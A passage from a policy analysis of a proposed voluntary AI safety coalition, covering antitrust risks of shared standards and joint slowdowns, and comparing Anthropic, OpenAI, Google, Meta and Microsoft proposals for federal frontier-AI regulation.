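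### The case against relying on self-regulation

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, is one of the most persistent critics of leaving AI safety to the industry. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, published by the Brookings Institution in September 2026, he argues that laboratories must be made to take decisions in the public interest. After the White House accord, he objected in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord let the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

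*With AI we need both competition and safety*, an earlier Brookings article by Wheeler and Blair Levin, makes the economic argument that without enforceable standards for every company, some will cut corners for profit and leave society to bear the damage. Wheeler and Levin called this a "race to the bottom".

Other critics differ on how much of a role an industry body should have. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, accepts a narrow role for one, but not as a replacement for public oversight. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight behind it. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair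 Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

Most of the evidence supports Wheeler. Responsible Care had no effective sanctions, and its members improved no faster than non-members. Anthropic's reason for dropping its pause commitment is close to Wheeler's account of the race, though Wheeler concludes that the rules must bind everyone. Khan's version is too strong as a general rule, because INPO appears to have worked.

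The Gujarat audits also show a risk for Wheeler's side. They were compulsory under a court order and a regulator could punish offenders, yet nearly a third of the readings were false passes. A law that required AI audits but let developers choose and pay their auditors could fail in the same way.

### The case for starting without Congress

Supporters reply that a voluntary body can start before Congress acts and become compulsory later. CEPA's *A High Voltage Vision to Regulate AI*, written during the 2024 fight over a California AI safety bill, argued that Republican opposition and industry lobbying would block a similar law in Washington, but that a self-regulatory model might be politically acceptable. Hassabis's plan moves from voluntary reviews to a compulsory test, and the White House accord also left open the possibility of later legislation.

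Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, makes a different argument for a private body. He thinks AI companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standards and audits, and he prefers these to a regulator that the White House controls. His concern about White House control is reasonable given how often the administration changed its testing plans in 2026. But because his argument is for independence, SAFA would need to be independent of its founders as well as of the president.

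The supporters are right that a voluntary body can start sooner. Their claim that it will later become compulsory is less certain, and in two earlier cases the change took decades. Membership of FINRA's predecessor took more than four decades to become compulsory. The electricity industry set up a voluntary body for power grid reliability in 1968, and Congress made its standards enforceable only in 2005, in response to a 2003 blackout that affected about 50 million people.

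The 2023 commitments were a short trial of this idea in AI. The companies that signed said they would follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force. More than three years later, Congress had not passed a general law on frontier model safety. The commitments probably didn't cause the delay, since Congress had many other reasons not to act. Even so, SAFA's founders would have a stronger case if they named in advance the date or test results after which they would ask Congress to make SAFA's standards binding.

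## Could the coalition harm competition?

The coalition could harm competition, but how much depends on what its members agree to do. US law usually allows competitors to write a common test, and a fair one could help a little-known developer show customers that its model is safe. But SAFA's founders could write tests that raise their rivals' costs or keep some kinds of model off the market. An agreement to slow development would carry the greatest legal risk, because the companies would be promising each other to compete less.

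### The cartel charge

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, described a few dominant Silicon Valley companies as "a cartel by any other name" in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, which he published on 13 September, a day after Amodei called for a slower pace. He asked whether these companies should write safety rules for the whole world while also deciding how fast the technology advances. Gomez, whose own company's systems run inside banks and defense ministries, agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write the rules.

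He offers two precedents. In 1975 the SEC needed bond ratings for its capital rules, so it recognised three rating agencies without publishing how anyone else could qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they went on to give top ratings to subprime mortgage securities. In 1985 European carmakers lobbied for an exemption from competition law, arguing that cars were so complex and safety-critical that manufacturers had to control who sold and serviced them.

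The ratings precedent is mostly relevant to SAFA's plan to set qualifications for auditors. The SEC's list kept out new rating agencies rather than bond issuers, so SAFA should publish criteria that any competent assessor can meet. The carmakers, which used safety as a reason to control independent businesses, are a closer match for SAFA's founders.

A cartel usually means a group of competitors that agree to raise prices or restrict output. A shared test does neither, but a joint slowdown would restrict output. Gomez competes with the companies he accuses, so he has a commercial interest in the argument. But Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026) reports that Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, also described what the companies want as "cartel-like".

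Developers of open-weight models also worry that a few companies will end up controlling the technology. In July, Huang's open letter supporting these models attracted more than 50 signatories, including Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and Cohere, according to BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*. Cohere's co-founder Nick Frosst said that if users don't control the technology, it becomes a tool of "tech oligarchy control". OpenAI and Google signed later, but Anthropic did not. SAFA's founders are therefore not united against open models, although a company that signed could still vote for a test that open models tend to fail.

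The coalition's supporters say common standards prevent a worse outcome. According to *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026), Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued in early September that industry practices developed alongside government oversight could avoid a "race to the bottom". That argument is less persuasive for SAFA, which would have no government oversight.

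Supporters can also point out that the rules would cover few companies. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) notes that Amodei, Hassabis and Altman are concerned with the small class of models that could cause catastrophic or strategic harm. Hassabis would give open-source developers board seats. If SAFA did this, and the seats carried enough votes to influence its decisions, that would meet much of Gomez's objection.

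Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, doubts that a cartel could form, because Zuckerberg does not want to join one and technology executives are too competitive. Rivalry would make a slowdown fragile, since each company could gain by secretly speeding up. But it offers less protection against an unfair standard, because the coalition's three founders would all benefit from keeping out a fourth competitor.

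### How a safety standard can shut out rivals

The companies that build AI also help to design and market the evaluations used to test it, so these evaluations may be less neutral than they look. In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs argue that using evaluations to govern AI is therefore shifting power over policy. A standard can disadvantage a competitor even if everyone who wrote it cares about safety.

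A low threshold would require reviews of small developers even if their models posed little danger. A high threshold would spare them the reviews, but they could still lose sales if banks and government departments bought only from companies with the "Frontier Lab" label. The choice of benchmarks would also affect which companies are reviewed. For example, a threshold based on programming scores would cover a company that makes only coding tools.

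Testing a model costs roughly the same whether its developer is large or small. The example below uses invented figures and assumes that each review costs $5 million, including the developer's staff time.

| Hypothetical example | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $20 billion | $200 million |
| Models reviewed each year | 4 | 2 |
| Yearly cost of reviews | $20 million | $10 million |
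| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.1% | 5% |
| Share of revenue if fees were proportional to revenue | 0.15% | 0.15% |

The small developer would spend 50 times as large a share of its revenue on reviews, which could be enough to make it cancel a model or sell itself to a larger company. If the two developers instead split the $30 million in proportion to revenue, the small one would pay about $300,000. The large one would pay about $9.7 million more, less than 0.05% of its revenue. SAFA could therefore fix most of this problem cheaply, but its founders would have to vote to take on some of their competitors' costs.

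*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports Zuckerberg's argument that delaying a release "even by a month" could make the United States lose its lead. If every developer waited the same 30 days, the wait itself would give none of them an advantage over the others. But a company with one product might have nothing new to sell in the meantime, while Google would still have its advertising business. A newcomer might also wait longer for a review to start, because good assessors are scarce and the largest developers already have agreements with several of them.

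**Competitors' plans.** A developer that submits a model to SAFA reveals roughly when the model will launch and how good it is. If SAFA borrowed staff from its founders or showed individual results to its board, Google could learn that a smaller rival was about to overtake it and cut its own prices before the rival launched. The founders would also learn about each other's plans, which could make it easier for them to compete less hard without agreeing to do so. SAFA could reduce both risks by employing its own reviewers and keeping unpublished results from the board.

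Altman's proposed international forum would make AI technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). For a startup that builds its product on OpenAI's models, losing access to them could be far worse than paying for a test. A supplier can usually choose its own customers, but competing suppliers that agreed to refuse the same customer could face a claim that they had organised a boycott.

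### Tests that open-weight models can't pass

Suppose a standard required developers to fix any serious jailbreak within 48 hours. The developer of an open-weight model couldn't comply, because it can't recall the copies people have downloaded. A rule that safeguards must survive determined attack would cause the same difficulty. Open-weight models would fail either rule because of how developers release them, even if the models were too weak to do serious harm.

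Such rules aren't necessarily just an excuse to exclude competitors, because a release that can't be undone does call for stronger evidence. But the rules should focus on the harm a model could do. SAFA could test what a model can do without its safeguards and compare that with what people can already do using the internet and existing open models. A weak open model would pass this test, and the developer of a dangerous one could check why it failed.

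At some level of capability, every open-weight model would fail this test too. Their developers would then lose a business, and customers would lose a product they can run privately and without depending on one supplier. SAFA's founders are badly placed to decide alone when the danger justifies these losses, because they sell access to closed models that compete with open ones.

### Antitrust law on shared standards

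The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal without weighing their benefits. They usually judge joint standards under the more flexible "rule of reason", considering whether an agreement does competition more harm than good. A successful private plaintiff can normally collect three times its losses, so even a small risk of losing a lawsuit can deter cooperation.

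*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) shows how a competitor can misuse a standards body. The society published a safety code for boilers. Hydrolevel sold a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low, and an executive from its main competitor was vice-chairman of the subcommittee responsible for that part of the code. The competitor worked with the subcommittee's chairman on an inquiry to the society, and the chairman then drafted the official reply. The reply cast doubt on the safety of devices like Hydrolevel's, and the competitor used it to discourage customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable because the chairman and vice-chairman had acted with its apparent authority, even though the society hadn't approved the scheme or profited from it.

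SAFA could face the same liability if a founder's employee used a committee post to issue a misleading ruling on a competitor's model. To guard against this, it could bar employees from ruling on competitors' products and give developers a quick appeal to people outside the industry.

In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), steel conduit makers abused a vote on a safety standard. A private fire-safety association was considering whether its electrical code should allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires in buildings. The steel conduit makers recruited about 230 people to join and vote against the proposal, which lost 394 to 390. They had followed the letter of the association's rules, and they argued that their campaign was protected lobbying because many state and local governments turned the code into law. The Supreme Court rejected that defense, noting that people with economic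 interests in the result had set the standard.

The case raises a particular concern about SAFA's voting rules. If the founders held most of the votes, they could, without recruiting anyone, defeat a proposal that helped open-weight models.

The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 gives standards organisations some antitrust protection. Courts must judge their standards work under the rule of reason. An organisation that notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in time can limit damages to a plaintiff's actual losses instead of three times that amount. To qualify, it must have open procedures, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and decisions by consensus. A body in which three companies alone chose the tests would probably not qualify. The Act protects the organisation but not the companies that take part in it, so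 SAFA's founders could still face triple damages.

The law gives competitors much more freedom to lobby together. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after Supreme Court cases from 1961 and 1965, they may jointly ask the government for a law that would hurt their rivals, as long as the request isn't a sham. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore jointly ask Congress to make their test compulsory for Cohere and Meta. They would lose this protection if they agreed privately to impose the same test through the market.

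### Sharing results, sharing tests and slowing down

| What the companies do | Main antitrust concern | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share information about dangers | Reports may reveal prices, costs or launch plans | Low if the reports cover only safety |
| Agree on a common test | The test may favor the companies that wrote it | Low to moderate, depending on who can take part |
| Agree to delay or slow development | Customers get new products later and have less choice | High |

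When Anthropic tells OpenAI about a jailbreak, both can protect their customers without competing any less. The risk to competition grows if Anthropic's report also describes an unreleased model or its computing budget. Independent staff could remove such details before passing the report on.

A common test is riskier because it can affect which products succeed. The risk is lower if outsiders help write the test and each company decides for itself what to do with the results. If the members agreed not to supply companies that failed the test, they would be much more exposed to a lawsuit.

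A company can lawfully slow its own releases, as OpenAI did when it halted the rollout of a model on 28 September. If it had halted the model in exchange for a promise that Google would do the same, customers could have argued that the two had agreed to restrict output. Good intentions might not have protected the companies. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe construction. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger.

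A narrow agreement would be easier to defend. For example, the companies could agree not to release a model that failed a specific biological-weapons test until they fixed the problem. This would resemble an ordinary product-safety standard, whereas an agreement to train fewer powerful models would restrict competition regardless of the test results. Courts have not yet ruled on either kind of agreement between AI developers.

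AI users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in California on 18 September, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They claim that the companies agreed to slow development, largely on the day Amodei published his essay, and that the slowdown would make paid subscriptions less valuable. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the alleged agreement as public.

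The users will probably need more than statements of support for Amodei's essay. Executives can independently favor a slower pace and say so without promising each other anything. Evidence that each company had made its slowdown conditional on the others' would be much more damaging. The suit still shows why lawyers might advise the companies not to discuss pace at SAFA meetings.

### The request for an exemption

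Amodei asked for antitrust permission so that competitors could coordinate a slower pace. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for this purpose. Lehane did not think the three companies needed a waiver for their work on safety. He and Amodei could both be right if Lehane was thinking only of common standards.

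FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration's "moat-digging" remark expresses the same suspicion, that large companies want rules to protect them from competitors. Some critics of big technology companies agree. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse".

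Some lawmakers were more sympathetic. According to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026), senators had earlier secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense policy legislation. No such exemption is known to have become law. On 23 July, Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Adam Schiff introduced a separate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026).

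The sponsors presented their bill mainly as a defense against Chinese espionage. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) lists endorsements from Google, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, among others. Google's representative said the bill would help companies work together on standards and benchmarks as well as threats.

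But the bill would also let companies agree to delay or limit the training, release or use of AI. The agreement would have to target a listed risk, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. Before starting, the companies would have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the restriction. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of their conduct served another purpose.

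These conditions are strict, but they leave gaps. The companies would have to give notice but wouldn't need approval, and the bill sets no maximum length for a delay. The notices would be secret, so a smaller developer might never learn the terms of an agreement that hurt it. The bill says explicitly that it doesn't permit price-fixing, dividing up markets or boycotts, but that statement applies only to the exemption for sharing information. Companies that agreed to a delay would still have to satisfy the test of purpose, and the attorney general could ask a court to stop them if the delay was likely to increase security risks overall.

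Representative Bob Latta's amendment, published by the House Rules Committee, would give the agencies more control. It would remove the protection if the attorney general or the FTC found that companies were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition. This would make abuse easier to stop, but it would also give an administration some leverage over companies it disliked.

Antitrust specialists mostly see less need for a new law. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the experts opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another thought any explicit coordination would require an exemption or guidance. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law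 already gives the companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

Before it launches, SAFA could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department would state whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The request could cover the membership rules, the common tests and what information the companies would share. A favorable letter wouldn't prevent private lawsuits, but it would make the work less risky, and applying for one would force the founders to explain how they would treat competitors.

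A joint slowdown would be much harder to clear this way. If tests showed that every developer needed to stop, a government order under a valid law would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the law instead of making a deal. No federal agency currently has a general power to issue one.

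## What federal law do the developers want?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all want Congress to regulate frontier AI, but they disagree about whether the government should be able to stop a model's release. Each published a plan in June 2026. Meta opposes a fixed review before release, and Microsoft's last known detailed plan is from 2023.

### The case for a national framework

Supporters of a federal law first argue that the risks of AI cross state borders. A developer in California can release a model that someone in Ohio uses the same afternoon, and a virus made with its help would spread from state to state. OpenAI argued in its blueprint for a federal framework, published on 2 June, that the most important safety problems are national and often international.

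Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, argued that states shouldn't have to manage national security risks or run highly technical reviews, because federal experts have more resources and access to classified systems. This is a strong argument for federal testing of hacking and weapons risks, but a weaker one for federal control of disclosure, since a state doesn't need classified information to make a company publish its safety rules.

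Developers would also prefer one national set of duties. Lehane warned that a patchwork of state laws would use up money and staff that could go into safety, especially at startups. But OpenAI wants frontier rules to cover only a handful of well-resourced laboratories, so they wouldn't apply to most startups anyway.

A law would also bind companies that don't volunteer. Meta, for example, would have to obey it whether or not it joined SAFA. In September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations told Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for compulsory independent audits and binding standards set by the government.

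Developers also have reason to want a law because it could restrain the government. In August, ARI (2026) complained that the administration was regularly blocking releases based on unspecified criteria. The best-known case is the June export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic*, they barred access by any foreign national, even inside the United States, and lasted 18 days. A statute could state the grounds for such an order and give the developer a quick appeal.

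### Anthropic's power to block

Anthropic wants an agency with legal authority to block or deter dangerous releases. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if badly designed. He says Anthropic previously asked only for transparency because nobody knew exactly how the risks would appear or how best to test for them. He thinks the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, has since put the danger beyond doubt.

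Under the *Advanced AI Framework* that Anthropic (2026) published with his essay, developers would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a safety framework, a "system card" describing each major new model, and a risk report at least every six months. The reports would also cover models used only inside the company if those were substantially riskier than the ones on sale.

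Anthropic says a reader of the public report should be able to reach much the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone with all the company's information. That standard is demanding, given how much evidence Anthropic removed from METR's report on its research in November.

Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would also have to engage at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, use the company's most capable models and publish a review. It would have to protect trade secrets, but could otherwise criticise the report and the company's conduct.

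Anthropic recognises that developers might shop around for a lenient evaluator. It suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and that highly rated ones be assigned to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. It also suggests paying evaluators from a common fund. These ideas are close to the changes that led pollution auditors in Gujarat to report more honestly, but Anthropic presents them as options, so Congress could adopt its plan without them.

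The power to block is narrower than the comparison with aviation suggests. An airliner needs a certificate before it carries passengers, whereas Anthropic's agency would act only after finding one of four violations:

- the developer hadn't completed or published the required reports or evaluation;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
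- the developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic offers several ways to prevent abuse of this power. One would require the agency to go to court for every remedy, and another would bar it from acting on its own judgment of the risk. If Congress chose both, a lenient evaluator could leave the agency with no grounds to act.

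The rules would apply to developers that train models using more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A company that earned $400 million and spent $800 million would be exempt even if its model was dangerous. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and that a threshold based on capability may make sense later.

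### OpenAI's central tester

OpenAI wants CAISI to become a permanent institution and the government's main tester of frontier models. Its director would report to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet official. CAISI would get more money, freedom to hire quickly at competitive pay, and access to classified computers.

Once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. CAISI would assess what a model could do, how well its safeguards worked and how much risk remained. It could recommend changes, but OpenAI says CAISI should not "approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to deploy the model, then publish the findings and its response.

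CAISI would also have a legal deadline. If it missed the deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. This would stop a slow agency from holding up the industry, but it would also let Congress weaken the tests by underfunding CAISI. The plan gives no date for the compulsory stage, which could be years away because CAISI's budget and leadership have been unsettled.

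OpenAI proposes two further checks. Each large developer would hire an outside auditor every year to review whether it follows the safety rules. Assessors certified by CAISI would periodically study what pre-release tests can miss, including powerful internal models and progress towards self-improving AI. Federal agencies would stop using frontier systems that nobody had properly evaluated, which would give developers a commercial reason to cooperate.

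The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised the blueprint for describing the override of state laws far more fully than the tests and institutions that would replace them. OpenAI can reply that it wanted officials and experts to settle the technical details, but those include who is covered and how long CAISI gets, which largely determine how strict the law would be.

OpenAI's position has strengthened since June. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called on 9 September for compulsory national rules before Congress adjourned. He wanted shared standards for when development should slow or stop, and wrote that industry standards should complement federal law, not replace it. In *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, Gold and Wu (2026) described OpenAI as the most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee.

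On 15 September OpenAI backed parts of a House bill, the FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the first time the company had supported a federal mandate for third-party assessment. The June blueprint had already included a call for such a mandate, so the change was OpenAI's support for text in a bill.

OpenAI went further on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. The statement sets out two principles, quoted by Downes (2026) in a piece with the same title. There should be evolving limits on how smart AI becomes relative to people, and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. Downes, a Canadian education technologist, thinks this amounts to no limits at all. That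 is too harsh, because a requirement to demonstrate safety could be very strict, but only if someone other than the developer judged the demonstration. In OpenAI's June plan, CAISI could not stop a developer that judged its own safeguards sufficient.

### Google's FARO

Google wants an industry-funded regulator under federal supervision, which its *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) calls a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. (Pielemeier and colleagues instead call it a "Federal AI Regulation Organization".) Lawfare traces the idea to one of its contributors, who proposed a FINRA-style AI regulator in April.

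FARO would pay market salaries, and its employees could hold security clearances. Its board would include independent directors and industry representatives, but Google doesn't say which group would have the majority. The Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department could supervise it. Any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. Google would start with a threshold of 10^26 operations. It considers computing power a poor measure, however, and would have NIST or FARO promptly replace the threshold with a test of capability. Anthropic's rules would cover a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations if its developer were large enough, but Google's initially would not.

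Before releasing a materially new frontier model, a company would attest to FARO that it had followed its own published safety framework and applied appropriate standards for testing and reducing risk. Once a year, an established audit firm would check whether the company had followed its framework. Auditors would examine the safety of the models themselves only after FARO had adopted technical standards.

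These audits would be easy to start, because professional auditors already know how to compare a company's conduct with its written procedures. But they would reveal little about whether the procedures were any good. The company would hire the auditor, supply a predefined set of documents and have a chance to correct problems before the report was final. The report would then go to FARO in confidence. Google reasonably wants to keep trade secrets and security flaws confidential, but a short public summary would do that too. Without a summary, outsiders couldn't judge how strict the auditor had been.

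Google's paper is also milder than the essay Hassabis published a month later. Hassabis would eventually require frontier models to pass the body's assessment before entering the US market. Google's paper asks for an attestation and, in the longer term, substantive audits, but does not say that a bad audit would stop a release. FARO could write and enforce binding rules, so it might later acquire the power to stop a release. For now, Hassabis's essay is weak evidence of what Google would support in a bill.

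### Meta's cooperation during training

In August, Zuckerberg set out Meta's position in the company's *The Future is for Everyone*. He proposes that leading laboratories give the government partly trained versions of new models, along with engineers to help it find and fix weaknesses in critical systems. He prefers this close cooperation to "a rigid process and review timeline", mainly because of competition. Rivals copy innovations within months, so he considers even a two-month lead extremely valuable.

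His plan has a clear advantage over the others because the government would see a model during training instead of shortly before its release. Defenders could start work earlier, and testers could find a dangerous ability while the developer could still change the training. However, the plan wouldn't require the developer to act on what the testers found.

Zuckerberg also worries more than the other executives about concentrated power. He argues that the most dangerous thing laboratories could do is train powerful models and keep them for themselves. This is a good argument against letting companies use secret models without supervision, but a time-limited review before release would still let Meta distribute its models widely afterwards.

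Meta would keep some checks inside the company. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Meta's independent board will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether releases meet them. Pielemeier and colleagues found no mention of external audits in the August essay. Meta accepted an outside auditor when it signed the White House accord the following month, but that doesn't show it wants a law requiring one.

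### Microsoft's old licensing plan

In 2023 Microsoft proposed a new regulator that would license both powerful models before deployment and the data centers that train them. Developers would notify the government before large training runs and publish yearly transparency reports. Operators of critical infrastructure would have "safety brakes" to disconnect a misbehaving system.

Microsoft is not known to have repeated or withdrawn this plan in 2026. In November, Pielemeier and colleagues still used the 2023 document as their main source for the company's position. They also quote Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, criticising the present arrangements as "regulation without transparent or complete rules". He seems to want clearer rules, but it is unclear whether he still wants licences. Nadella's praise for Hassabis's essay suggests support for a lighter system.

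### The five proposals compared

| Company | Who tests | Can anyone block a release? | Who audits, and who chooses them | What developers must disclose | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The developer and an independent evaluator; possibly a government agency later | Yes, on listed grounds and perhaps only through a court | An evaluator the developer engages; random assignment is an option | Safety framework, system cards and six-monthly risk reports; incidents go to the government within 15 days | Above 10^25 operations, if the developer also passes a revenue or spending threshold |
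| OpenAI | CAISI, before public release | No | An auditor the developer hires yearly, plus periodic reviews by CAISI-certified assessors | Safety framework, CAISI's findings and the developer's response; incident reports | The most capable models; no figure given |
| Google | The developer at first; independent auditors later | No explicit power | An established audit firm under contract to the developer | Safety framework; audit reports go only to FARO | Above 10^26 operations at first, then a capability threshold |
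| Meta | The developer, with government access during training | No | No external audit proposed in the August essay | No public reporting duty proposed | New advanced models from leading laboratories; no figure given |
| Microsoft (2023) | Outside testers, as part of licensing | Yes, by refusing a licence | Part of the licensing scheme | Yearly transparency reports and notice of large training runs | Powerful models; no figure known |

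Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans both cover models that a company keeps for its own use, Anthropic's through the risk reports and OpenAI's through the periodic assessments. Google's attestation applies only before a release, so it wouldn't cover a model that stayed inside the company.

### A model that fails two weeks before launch

Suppose a large American developer plans to start selling access to a closed model on 15 March. It trained the model with 3 × 10^26 operations, enough to exceed every numerical threshold in the table. On 1 March an outside tester finds that, even with safeguards on, the model gives a beginner serious help with making a dangerous virus. The developer adds a new filter and still wants to launch on time, but nobody yet knows whether the filter works.

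Today, no general federal law would make the company wait. The government could improvise with export controls, as it did in June, but an order aimed at foreign nationals is poorly suited to dealing with a virus that an American could make.

Microsoft's 2023 plan is the clearest proposal. Under it, the model would need a licence, which the regulator could refuse until the filter had passed another test.

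The outcome is less certain under Anthropic's plan. The company wouldn't have to report the failed test within 15 days, because that requirement covers incidents such as stolen weights or actual harm. It would have to disclose the test result in the system card when it released the model. The agency would have grounds to act if the company's own assessment or the evaluator's found that the risk was still significant despite the filter. But those grounds cover models "as deployed", and this one wouldn't be deployed until 15 March. Anthropic suggests temporary emergency orders for imminent catastrophic risks, which would lapse if a court didn't uphold them. Congress would need to specify that the agency could issue one before a launch.

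OpenAI's plan would let the launch go ahead. CAISI would recommend a better filter, and the developer would have to publish the finding and explain what it had done. A company with large corporate customers might well delay the launch to avoid that publicity. If it launched anyway, attackers would learn from the published finding that the model was worth trying. The proposed ban on government use wouldn't necessarily apply to a model that did badly, because it covers systems that nobody has evaluated.

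With FARO, much would depend on the developer's own framework. If it ruled out releasing a model with this ability until safeguards had proved effective, the developer couldn't release the model before then and honestly attest that it had complied. If the framework were vague, the developer could sign the attestation and launch, and an auditor might not look at the decision for months.

Under Meta's plan, the government might have found the problem long before March, but the developer would still decide what to do about it. Zuckerberg notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and rarely have, and he would adjust the strategy if harmful examples emerged. He would also control the physical materials and speed up the development of cures. Those measures are sensible, but waiting for an example is a poor way to handle this risk because the first one could be an epidemic.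 He accepts that a laboratory with a lead of more than a few months could take longer to reduce new risks, so a developer in a close race would have the least reason to wait.

If the model were open-weight, remedies after 15 March would do little good. Any power to block the model would have to apply before its release, and of the five plans, only Microsoft's old one clearly provides such a power.

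### What the coalition's members agree on

SAFA's three founders agree on more than their different proposals suggest. Axios found in July that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all wanted outside testing before release, American leadership and rules aimed only at the most powerful models. The three companies' June documents add duties that a single bill could include. Each developer would have to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, protect its model weights and undergo regular outside review.

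Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, went further in July, saying that "everyone at the frontier of AI" agreed on third-party testing. Meta's essay the following month made that claim hard to defend. Axios also wrote that all three executives proposed bodies that could limit access to dangerous systems. Altman's international forum could do so, but OpenAI's plan for American law would not give CAISI that power.

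The companies' most important disagreement is over the power to block a release, because that power determines what happens when a developer and a tester reach different conclusions. Anthropic wants evaluators to publish their reviews and OpenAI wants developers to publish CAISI's findings, but Google would keep audit reports confidential. The companies also disagree about when federal law should override state law.

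As far as is known, the three had issued no joint legislative text by early December. The closest they have come is the voluntary White House accord, which all three signed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House task force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

The companies may have no joint text because they can't agree on the power to block. Antitrust law doesn't explain it, since competitors are allowed to lobby together. Without a joint text, a legislator who wants a weak law can cite OpenAI's plan against Anthropic's. A joint text that covered only the duties they already share would still be useful, provided they presented it as a minimum.

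Congress has meanwhile moved past some of the companies' plans. Hashim and colleagues describe three serious bills, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, much like Microsoft's 2023 plan.
- The revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organisations and set no binding federal safety standards.
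- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let CAISI limit how quickly developers increase their models' capabilities.

OpenAI supported parts of the earlier version of the FRONTIER Act in September, so its support isn't evidence that the company now accepts a power to block. The SAFE AI Act, the only one of the three with formal backing from both parties, would give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to come into force. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would not apply until mid-2028, more than a year after SAFA's founders hope to open their voluntary body.

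## Should federal law override state AI laws?

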